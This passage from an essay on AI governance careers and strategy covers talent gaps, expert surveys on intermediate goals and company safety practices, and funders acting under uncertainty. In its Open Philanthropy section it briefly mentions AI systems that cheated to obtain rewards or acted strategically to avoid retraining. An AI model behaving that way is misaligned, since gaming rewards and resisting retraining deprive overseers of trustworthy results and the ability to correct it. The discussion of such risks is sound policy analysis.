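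Neither figure shows how many of these people would have entered the field anyway. GovAI could estimate this better by following the applicants it narrowly turned down. If 40% of them had similar jobs a year later, the fellowship would account for the difference of 20 percentage points, or about 16 of the 81 fellows in 2025. If 55% did, the fellowship would account for about four. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison, and Clay was still looking for someone to help him with the question.

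### "Talent gaps" and a year of applications

Flynn's readers had been hearing for two years that the movement was short of people. 80,000 Hours popularised the idea in *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015) and tried to correct it in *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* (November 2018). It admitted that the growing confusion was "partly our fault" and explained that fields are short of specific skills, hardly ever of talent in general. In April 2019 it added a warning to the original article that it might mislead anyone who read it without the correction.

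Flynn had been more precise, since he named the skill and told most readers that there was no job for them. But he also told everyone who wanted to work in the field that they were wanted and that their expected value was "extremely high". A capable reader could easily have concluded that a job would turn up.

In early 2019, a writer using a pseudonym published *After one year of applying for EA jobs*, which lists 20 applications to organisations in or near effective altruism. The applications took seven to eight weeks of full-time work and produced no offers. An application to FHI's scholars programme took 50 hours and ended after the second work test. The writer summed up the message the movement seemed to send: "when we said that we need people, we meant capable people. Not you." The writer had ranked 16th among about 6,000 German medical students and had published eight peer-reviewed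 papers.

A commenter who did get into the programme had spent at least 220 hours on changing career in 2018. They had also flown from Germany to a conference in San Francisco, which cost between 10% and 50% of their available savings.

These are two people's experiences, but the programme's acceptance rates show that such competition was normal. They don't refute Flynn's claim about disentanglement, because an organisation can reject hundreds of good applicants and still lack the rare one it needs. They are harder to reconcile with his description of operations as "badly overlooked and neglected". The same writer reached the final interview for two project management posts at FHI, one of them with GovAI, and got neither. Either the shortage of operations staff had eased by then, or FHI was being very selective despite it.

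### Preparing for a "crunch time"

Luke Muehlhauser, who had commented on Flynn's draft, gave a newer version of the advice in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* in July 2021. He started from much the same problem, that nobody knew with confidence which goals were worth pursuing. He therefore advised people to choose projects and jobs largely for what they would learn from them, and to build credibility, "both deserved and perceived", over many years of service, so that they could act when it mattered most.

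He called that time an "AI crunch time", a period of one to 20 years when people might make the decisions that most affect how transformative AI turns out. If it came before 2100, he thought it would most likely begin between 2025 and 2060 and last two to 15 years. He expected many of the decisions to fall to officials in the United States, China and a few other places, to technology companies with very large computing resources, such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and perhaps to a few chip companies. He offered no argument for these guesses, and warned that many of the most important decisions might come earlier.

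This changed what people were preparing for. Flynn's mobilisation would start once researchers had found a direction, but Muehlhauser's crunch time could start before then. His range of dates for it was too wide to plan a career around. A graduate who entered government in 2021 would have been a junior official if crunch time began in 2025, and close to retirement if it began in 2060.

Muehlhauser also reversed the recommended order of learning. He advised that, in most cases, people who wanted to work on the big strategic questions should first study many subjects, talk to veterans and work in government or at a leading AI company, ideally both. Alternatively, they could take a narrow question from someone who already had that background. He gave this advice after he and several others had tried such research without obviously gaining much strategic clarity. His advice is close to the view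 of the 2017 commenter who thought the field lacked operational experience more than conceptual skill.

### Who was in place by 2023?

Several people from Flynn's circle reached influential posts. Jade Leung, whose objection he had printed in an endnote, helped to found GovAI and then led OpenAI's governance work. According to GovAI's *Jade Leung*, she is now chief technology officer of the UK AI Security Institute and advises the prime minister on AI. Miles Brundage had worked at the US Department of Energy, Oxford and OpenAI by the time he wrote *FAQs and general advice on AI policy* (Brundage, 2024), and people were asking him for career advice several times a week. Other examples are Anderljung, who worked on the EU's code of practice, and the former CSET staff in the White House.

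GovAI's *U.S. AI Policy Program* lists the National Security Council, the Senate and the Commerce Department among the places where its alumni, affiliates and staff have worked. The 2025 fellows went on to jobs at institutions including the UK AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

So some people with the right knowledge were ready when governments wanted it. It is much less certain that Flynn's advice put them in that position. Leung and Brundage were already close enough to the field in 2017 to comment on his draft, and CSET hired many of its staff from the security agencies. Flynn aimed the advice at outsiders who would spend years building career capital. Nobody has tracked how many of them reached an influential post, or compared them with similar people who ignored the advice. The evidence is a list of successes, which leaves out people who prepared for AI policy and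 ended up elsewhere.

Some evidence also suggests that too few people were ready. Ben Garfinkel, who now directs GovAI, wrote at the start of 2026 that expertise and staff inside the key institutions, especially government bodies, were usually "uncomfortably scarce". GovAI trains such people, so it has an interest in saying this. The 18,000 applications for 81 places suggest that a lack of volunteers did not cause the scarcity.

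Flynn ran unsuccessfully for Congress in 2022. This was consistent with his advice to try for powerful posts even when success is unlikely, and a single defeat is no evidence about whether the advice was good.

### The advice in 2026

80,000 Hours used to tell people that concrete policy had to wait, but it now argues that work on policies for the largest risks should begin "even before we know what those risks will be". It still thinks many of the most important questions are poorly defined, which was half of Flynn's diagnosis, but treats this as a limitation researchers have to work with.

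| | Flynn, 2017 | Muehlhauser, 2021 | 80,000 Hours, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who should try strategic research? | People who have already succeeded at it, and others as a test | Mostly people with experience in government or at an AI company | People whose trial work gets good feedback |
| What should others do? | Build career capital and wait for a direction | Build credibility for a decisive period | Build career capital and watch for openings |
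| When should concrete policy work start? | When the strategy is clear, with a few exceptions | On a few goals already, on the rest when they are clearer | Now |

Descriptions of the researcher have become much more ordinary. 80,000 Hours considers AI policy "a lot like any other research field" and regards previous research experience as the most important qualification. It advises beginners to write an analysis, publish it on a blog and ask people they respect for feedback. If the response is still poor after a month or so and they aren't making much progress, it advises them to stop putting much time into working alone and suggests they may do better in a fellowship or a graduate programme. This advice is easier to follow than "do magic", and it allows that a weak start may reflect a lack of teaching. But it may select for competent policy analysts and miss the unusual talent Flynn was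 looking for.

GovAI has meanwhile begun to recruit for other skills. In 2026 it planned to try out a fellowship track for people with experience in communications, advocacy, operations and fundraising, because demand for them was rising. Flynn had expected most of the need for communications and lobbying to come only after researchers had found a direction.

The advice still includes building career capital. *The US AI policy landscape*, an 80,000 Hours guide, warns people against looking only at AI jobs early in a policy career. An intern in Congress may spend most of the day answering telephones, but will meet people and learn how laws get made. The guide also tells readers to prepare for "policy windows", moments when a crisis or discovery suddenly makes action possible. Anyone who takes up a subject only after the window opens may be too late. The guide's example is COVID-19, when people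 who had spent years on biosecurity very quickly became trusted advisers.

These recommendations conflict if the most important decisions on AI are only a few years away. The guide suggests that people who expect those decisions within three to five years should specialise earlier, for instance by considering jobs as congressional staff, which often require only a bachelor's degree and can lead to faster promotion. A credential that takes five years to earn is of little use to someone with that forecast.

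## Surveys of agreement among AI governance researchers

Flynn wanted most people to prepare until researchers had found a direction. If disentanglement was working, people who followed the subject closely should have grown more confident about which goals to pursue. Luke Muehlhauser was in a good position to notice, because he had to choose such goals to spend Open Philanthropy's money on AI governance. He described what he knew in 2020 and 2021, and other researchers then surveyed informed people to find out how far they agreed.

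### Grants under sign uncertainty

Muehlhauser was looking for intermediate goals, which are more specific than "reduce AI risk" but broader than a single intervention. Better security at AI companies is an example. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, from 2020, he named two goals whose value he could not judge. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or increase it by favouring countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make politics less zero-sum by speeding up economic growth, or leave too little time to develop and test safeguards. Flynn had been unsure about regulation for much the same reason three years earlier.

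A footnote illustrates how uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm raises a funder's expected cost per unit of benefit. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing. Its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 each. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm lowers the expected value to 20 units and doubles the cost to $50,000 each. A funder willing to pay at most $30,000 a unit would reject this grant, even though it is twice as likely to help as to harm, because at that price the funder could accept only about a 7% chance of harm.

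Open Philanthropy kept making grants. The post lists 37 made since 2015 at least partly for their effect on AI governance, 17 of them in 2020. Much of the money went to research, to training and advice for officials, and to helping people enter the field. Open Philanthropy also backed a few goals that Muehlhauser had come to think worthwhile, such as better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system is safe and secure. He had no concrete list of such goals because his expectations about what would help were still changing.

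Muehlhauser was no more confident a year later. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance*, he drew on hundreds of hours of discussion with other veterans of the field and reported "very little consensus" on which intermediate goals would do more good than harm. The veterans also disagreed about whether faster AI progress raises or lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe, whether anyone could reliably align a superhuman system built with existing methods, and how a catastrophe would most likely happen. He thought there might be even less consensus than a few years before.

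Muehlhauser suggested that this was partly because there were more veterans and so more views. If 80% of researchers give the same answer to a question, five picked at random will all agree about a third of the time, but twenty will all agree only about 1% of the time. A growing field can therefore seem more divided to somebody who talks to everyone in it, even if opinion has not changed. Muehlhauser's impression is weak evidence that the field was becoming more divided, but it is fairly good evidence against the convergence that successful disentanglement should have produced, because he had money to spend and good reason to welcome a goal that people agreed on.

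### Three bottlenecks

Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks, each of which made the others harder to work around. One was a shortage of longtermists, people who give great weight to the distant future. He guessed that there were a few thousand. About 6,500 people were active in effective altruism, and roughly 40% of survey respondents put the long-term future first, which gives about 2,600. Few of them had the skills or interest to work on AI governance.

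A funder can get around this shortage by paying other people to pursue useful goals, whatever their motives. But Muehlhauser did not know which goals were useful, because the field lacked strategic clarity and could not forecast well enough. He could have paid outsiders to find out, but it was hard to define projects that would answer the question unless the researchers were thinking about the long term themselves.

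That last difficulty is close to Flynn's original diagnosis but narrower, since Muehlhauser could name research on AI forecasting and semiconductors that he had found informative. The field had produced well-posed questions and answered some of them well, but the answers had only slightly clarified what to aim for. Muehlhauser pointed out that a goal's value depends on many factors, and researchers had studied only a few of them in depth.

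A reader who had helped governments with long-term planning was surprised to hear that several people had tried disentanglement research and made little progress. The reader thought that almost nobody had tried, because serious attempts should have left public traces, such as lists of plausible goals, descriptions of possible near-term futures or records of planning exercises, and there were very few. Staff at several research organisations had also told the reader that this kind of policy research was not happening, or that it was somebody else's job. The reader had found it fairly easy to identify a goal that seemed good, which was to make sure that influential people are well equipped to make decisions about AI when the time comes. Two policies followed from this goal: clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI, and regulation that experts design around outcomes.

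Muehlhauser replied that there had been a fair amount of such work over the years, but much of it was private. It had usually failed to convince anyone who did not already sympathise with its conclusions. There was no consensus even on the goal of making governments better informed about AI, though some objectors thought it unimportant rather than harmful.

The two accounts are compatible. People may have made many private attempts and hardly any public ones, in which case outsiders could neither build on them nor find their mistakes. The reasons for objecting to a goal also matter. Flynn had asked people to hold back because they might do lasting damage. If critics think only that a goal will achieve little, pursuing it may waste money, but nobody needs to wait.

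### Clarity, consensus and coherence

Muehlhauser noted that Open Philanthropy did not need experts to agree before it spent large sums on a goal, although he thought agreement and clarity usually went together. Maas (2022), in *Strategic Perspectives on Transformative AI Governance*, developed the distinction. In this series of posts, Matthijs Maas separated three things that a field might want:

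- Strategic clarity is a well-grounded account of the problem that leads to a plan of action.
- Strategic consensus means that almost everyone shares the same plan.
- Strategic coherence means that different groups' efforts do not badly damage one another.

Maas was unsure whether the field needed consensus. Several groups with clear but different plans might serve it better than a single shared plan, as long as their efforts were coherent.

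He named 14 approaches and left a fifteenth slot for any he had missed. The "exploratory" approach is close to Flynn's position from 2017: "We remain too uncertain to meaningfully or safely act", so the priority is research. Some of the other approaches conflict. Supporters of a "partisan" approach want to help one developer win the race to advanced AI, while supporters of a "coalitional" approach want a joint project to avoid a race. Some approaches involve talking openly to policymakers about human-level AI, and others involve avoiding the subject.

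One commenter identified with ten of the approaches and thought people should pursue more or less all of them as opportunities arose. Maas also preferred a mixture, combining research with five other approaches, but his choice depended on facts that nobody yet knew. He would have changed the mixture if advanced AI seemed very close, and switched to delaying or preventing its development if making AI safe seemed very unlikely to succeed.

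A survey can measure consensus but is a poor measure of clarity. Respondents may share a mistake, especially if they have the same funders and read the same papers, or a minority may understand the problem while everybody else is confused. Surveys can help measure coherence if they report the spread of answers as well as the average. Suppose ten people score two goals on a scale from −2 to 2. All ten give the first goal a 1. Seven give the second a 2, one gives it a 0 and two give it a −2. Both goals average 1, but only the second is likely to lead people to work against one another.

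### A survey of 53 intermediate goals

Open Philanthropy commissioned a survey that addressed Muehlhauser's problem directly. In October and November 2022, the research organisation Rethink Priorities sent its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* to 229 people it thought knowledgeable about the field, and 107 replied. The survey asked how they would feel about funding going to each of 53 intermediate goals, and which other goals they would add.

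Respondents also described their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity might manage transformative AI and get lasting good results. They estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and said when they expected transformative AI to arrive. An analyst could use these answers to check whether people who disagreed about a goal also disagreed about the risk or the timing.

The public announcement describes the questions but gives none of the answers. Rethink Priorities kept its summary in a folder that readers at first had to request access to. It later let anyone with the link read the summary, but still expected them to follow its rules on sharing the contents. The survey may have helped Open Philanthropy and other funders, but it could do little about the problem Muehlhauser's critic had noticed, that the field did this kind of work out of public view.

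The list of goals was itself an advance. Open Philanthropy had no concrete list in 2020, and two years later researchers had described 53 candidate goals in enough detail for other people to judge them. This work counts as disentanglement in Flynn's sense, regardless of what the respondents thought of the goals.

### Fifty practices for AI companies

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results of a GovAI survey that asked experts what companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) should do. The survey defined AGI as AI that equals or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks. GovAI invited 92 people from AI companies, universities, think tanks and other organisations, and 51 replied between 26 April and 8 May 2023. Respondents rated 50 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to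 2 (strongly agree).

On average, 85.2% of respondents agreed with a practice and 4.6% disagreed. A majority supported 49 of the 50 practices. The exception was notifying other AI companies before releasing powerful models, which about 42% supported. Most of the rest were neutral or did not know, and 13% opposed it.

| Companies should | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Assess risks before releasing a powerful model | 1.9 |
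| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Commission outside audits of models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Raise security in line with capabilities, eventually to the level of an intelligence agency | 1.4 |
| Register large training runs with a government body | 1.1 |
| Notify a government body before releasing a powerful model | 0.9 |
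| Let researchers from rival companies examine models before release | 0.7 |
| Avoid releasing models much more capable than any existing one | 0.6 |
| Notify other AI companies before releasing a powerful model | 0.4 |

Non-response could not have overturned the main result. Fifty of the 51 respondents supported each of the most popular practices, such as outside audits. Even if all 41 people who did not reply had been opposed, 54% of those invited would still have been in favour. The choice of whom to invite is a bigger problem than non-response. Schuett and colleagues acknowledged that they had probably favoured experts they already knew, and they included few people from fields like aviation safety or nuclear power.

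Respondents from AI companies were the most supportive, with an average score of 1.54, compared with 1.36 for think tanks and nonprofits and 1.16 for academics. This may be partly because Schuett and colleagues took some of the practices from what companies already did or planned to do. Company staff were less supportive than academics of notifying governments, at 0.5 against 1.5, but with so few people, a difference that large could easily be due to chance. The overall gap between the groups is also less certain than it looks, because the statistical test treated every rating as a separate observation, although each person gave dozens of them.

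Muehlhauser, Dafoe and Matheny were among the respondents who let GovAI publish their names. Muehlhauser took part less than two years after reporting very little consensus, and the survey found a great deal.

### Why both findings can be true

The wording of the statements partly explains the agreement. They call for "appropriate" safety restrictions and for a pause when capabilities are "sufficiently" dangerous. Someone who thinks companies should pause today can agree with the second statement, and so can someone who expects no reason to pause for 20 years. Schuett and colleagues suspected that abstract wording had raised agreement, and wrote that the reasons, methods and timing were still open to debate. They defended the wording as a way to find broad support that others could turn into specific rules.

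Respondents could also agree with every practice without having to choose between them. When Schuett and colleagues asked them for practices missing from the list, they suggested 50 more. Only two of these came from more than one person: an internal review board, and a promise to stop competing with a rival that is close to AGI and help it instead. The answers are a sign that respondents' priorities overlapped little when they had to come up with practices themselves, though people may naturally notice different omissions.

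Even with precise wording, people who expect different dangers can have good reasons to support the same practice. Suppose one researcher thinks there is an 80% chance that the main danger is a reckless rival and a 20% chance that it is a war between great powers. Another thinks the reverse. The table gives invented values to two goals.

| Goal | Value if the danger is a reckless rival | Value if the danger is war | Expected value for the first researcher | Expected value for the second |
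|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audits of AI models | 5 | 3 | 4.6 | 3.4 |
| A larger national lead in AI | 10 | −10 | 6 | −6 |

Both researchers would say in a survey that audits are good, although they disagree completely about the larger lead. The first would rather spend money on the lead than on audits, so their agreement about audits would not determine how to divide a budget between the two goals. This is consistent with the 2021 survey of risk scenarios, whose respondents disagreed about which catastrophe was most likely.

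GovAI's results have a similar pattern. Support was highest for checks that a company can carry out alone or with a contractor, and lower for practices that affect its relations with rivals and governments. Whether a company should warn its competitors, for instance, is a strategic question, because it depends on whether the warning would slow the race or speed it up. The pattern is only suggestive, because the questions about the three lowest-scoring practices were optional and around a quarter of respondents skipped them, and some respondents may have thought the practices impractical rather than undesirable.

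Agreement on practices also produced new research questions. At a workshop attended by 21 of the invited experts, Schuett and colleagues asked what was preventing companies from developing and adopting best practices. Some of the answers would have been familiar in 2017, including a lack of agreed definitions and different expectations about when AGI would arrive. Others were practical concerns that companies may accept lower profits for safety only if their rivals do the same, that competition law may discourage cooperation, and that plaintiffs could use a published risk assessment against a company in court.

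The participants suggested studying how to set a computing threshold and adjust it over time, how outsiders can examine a model without learning a company's secrets, and how to monitor a model's use while protecting privacy. A specialist could start work on any of these questions. They came from people who had agreed on a practice and wanted to make it work, but had not first settled the strategic problem. Governments have since written several of the practices into law.

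### Goals that suit different strategies

Around January 2026, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, published *Strategic Visions in AI Governance* by Delaney, Kostylew and colleagues. The report sorts goals by how much they depend on strategy. It describes nine visions of how the world could get through the transition to powerful AI, which differ in how far governments are involved, whether development is concentrated in one project or spread across many, and how the great powers deal with one another. Delaney and colleagues rated each vision on how feasible it was and how well it would deal with three dangers: misaligned AI taking over, wars caused by competition over AI, and a small group using AI to seize power.

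Delaney and colleagues then asked which policy goals each vision would favour. Better cybersecurity at AI companies was desirable in almost all of them. A larger American lead over China was less valuable in visions that involve preserving an international balance of power. Two people who prefer different visions could therefore disagree about the lead but both support better security. Delaney and colleagues traced the choice of vision to factual uncertainties, or "cruxes", such as how fast AI will progress and how much it will change relations between countries.

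This is close to the kind of claim Garfinkel wanted to be able to make in 2017, that a policy would help in some scenarios but not in others. GovAI's respondents had also supported strong security. The goal has broad appeal because people who want the United States to stay ahead do not want China to steal its models, and people who fear misuse do not want criminals to steal them.

The ratings are the subjective judgements of four researchers, and a goal that helps under every vision may help only a little under each. A government that pursued only such goals might improve security everywhere and still do nothing about the race between countries. The distinction also raises doubts about the field's best-known policy success, the American ban on selling advanced chips to China. Unlike the value of better security, the value of the ban depends on the vision, because the ban aimed for the largest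 possible lead.

### Acting without strategic clarity

In Open Philanthropy's 2025 essay *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen quoted Muehlhauser's 2020 questions at length and wrote that there was still "substantial uncertainty and expert disagreement" about how AI would develop and what different policies would do. They responded by "testing out different theories of change" and adapting to the results.

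Berger and Oehlsen nevertheless thought governments had many tools that they "can and should use right now", and gave California's SB 53 as an example of a proposal they valued. They were usually sceptical of rules aimed at smaller harms. Muehlhauser had asked whether tighter regulation would help or hurt overall. Breaking that question into smaller ones about particular regulations had made it easier to act on, because Berger and Oehlsen could support a regulation without answering the overall question.

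New evidence had also helped. Berger and Oehlsen pointed to AI systems that cheated to get rewards or behaved strategically to avoid retraining, and to rapid improvement in virology. The heads of leading AI companies had publicly accepted that catastrophic risks deserved attention.

As part of its method, Open Philanthropy supported people who disagreed with it and with each other. It funded one group that found language models could help people with little laboratory training develop new pathogens, and another that found existing models did not substantially increase the risk of a biological attack, though the two groups studied somewhat different conditions. Open Philanthropy also ran an essay contest and gave the top prize to a paper that strongly challenged its views on AI risk.

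One of Flynn's readers had recommended this sort of trial and error in 2017. Whether it works depends on how well a trial reveals a policy's effects. Suppose that a policy is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10 overall, and that a tenth of its effect comes in a trial year. If the trial shows for certain whether the policy is good, and the government continues only with a good one, the expected value of starting is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. If the trial gives the right answer 70% of the time, the value falls to 1.8, and if it is right half the time, the value is zero. These figures assume that the government can stop after a year.

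Many of the measures that people agreed on meet these conditions fairly well. A company that runs a useless test for dangerous capabilities can replace it, and may learn something about the next test even from a poor one. Work like this needed less clarity than Flynn had assumed. He had already accepted the principle by making a few exceptions to his advice to wait. Later researchers found many more such measures, although most of GovAI's were for companies and his were for governments.

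Trial and error works less well for the goals on which people still disagree. Berger and Oehlsen thought it very important for democracies to keep their competitive advantage in AI over authoritarian countries, which is close to the goal whose value, according to Delaney and colleagues, depends on the strategic vision. A funder can learn within a year or two whether a new test finds dangerous capabilities or whether a fellowship's graduates get useful jobs. But it cannot run a trial to learn whether a larger lead makes a war over AI less likely, and if a larger lead doesn't, the funder may find out only when a war begins.
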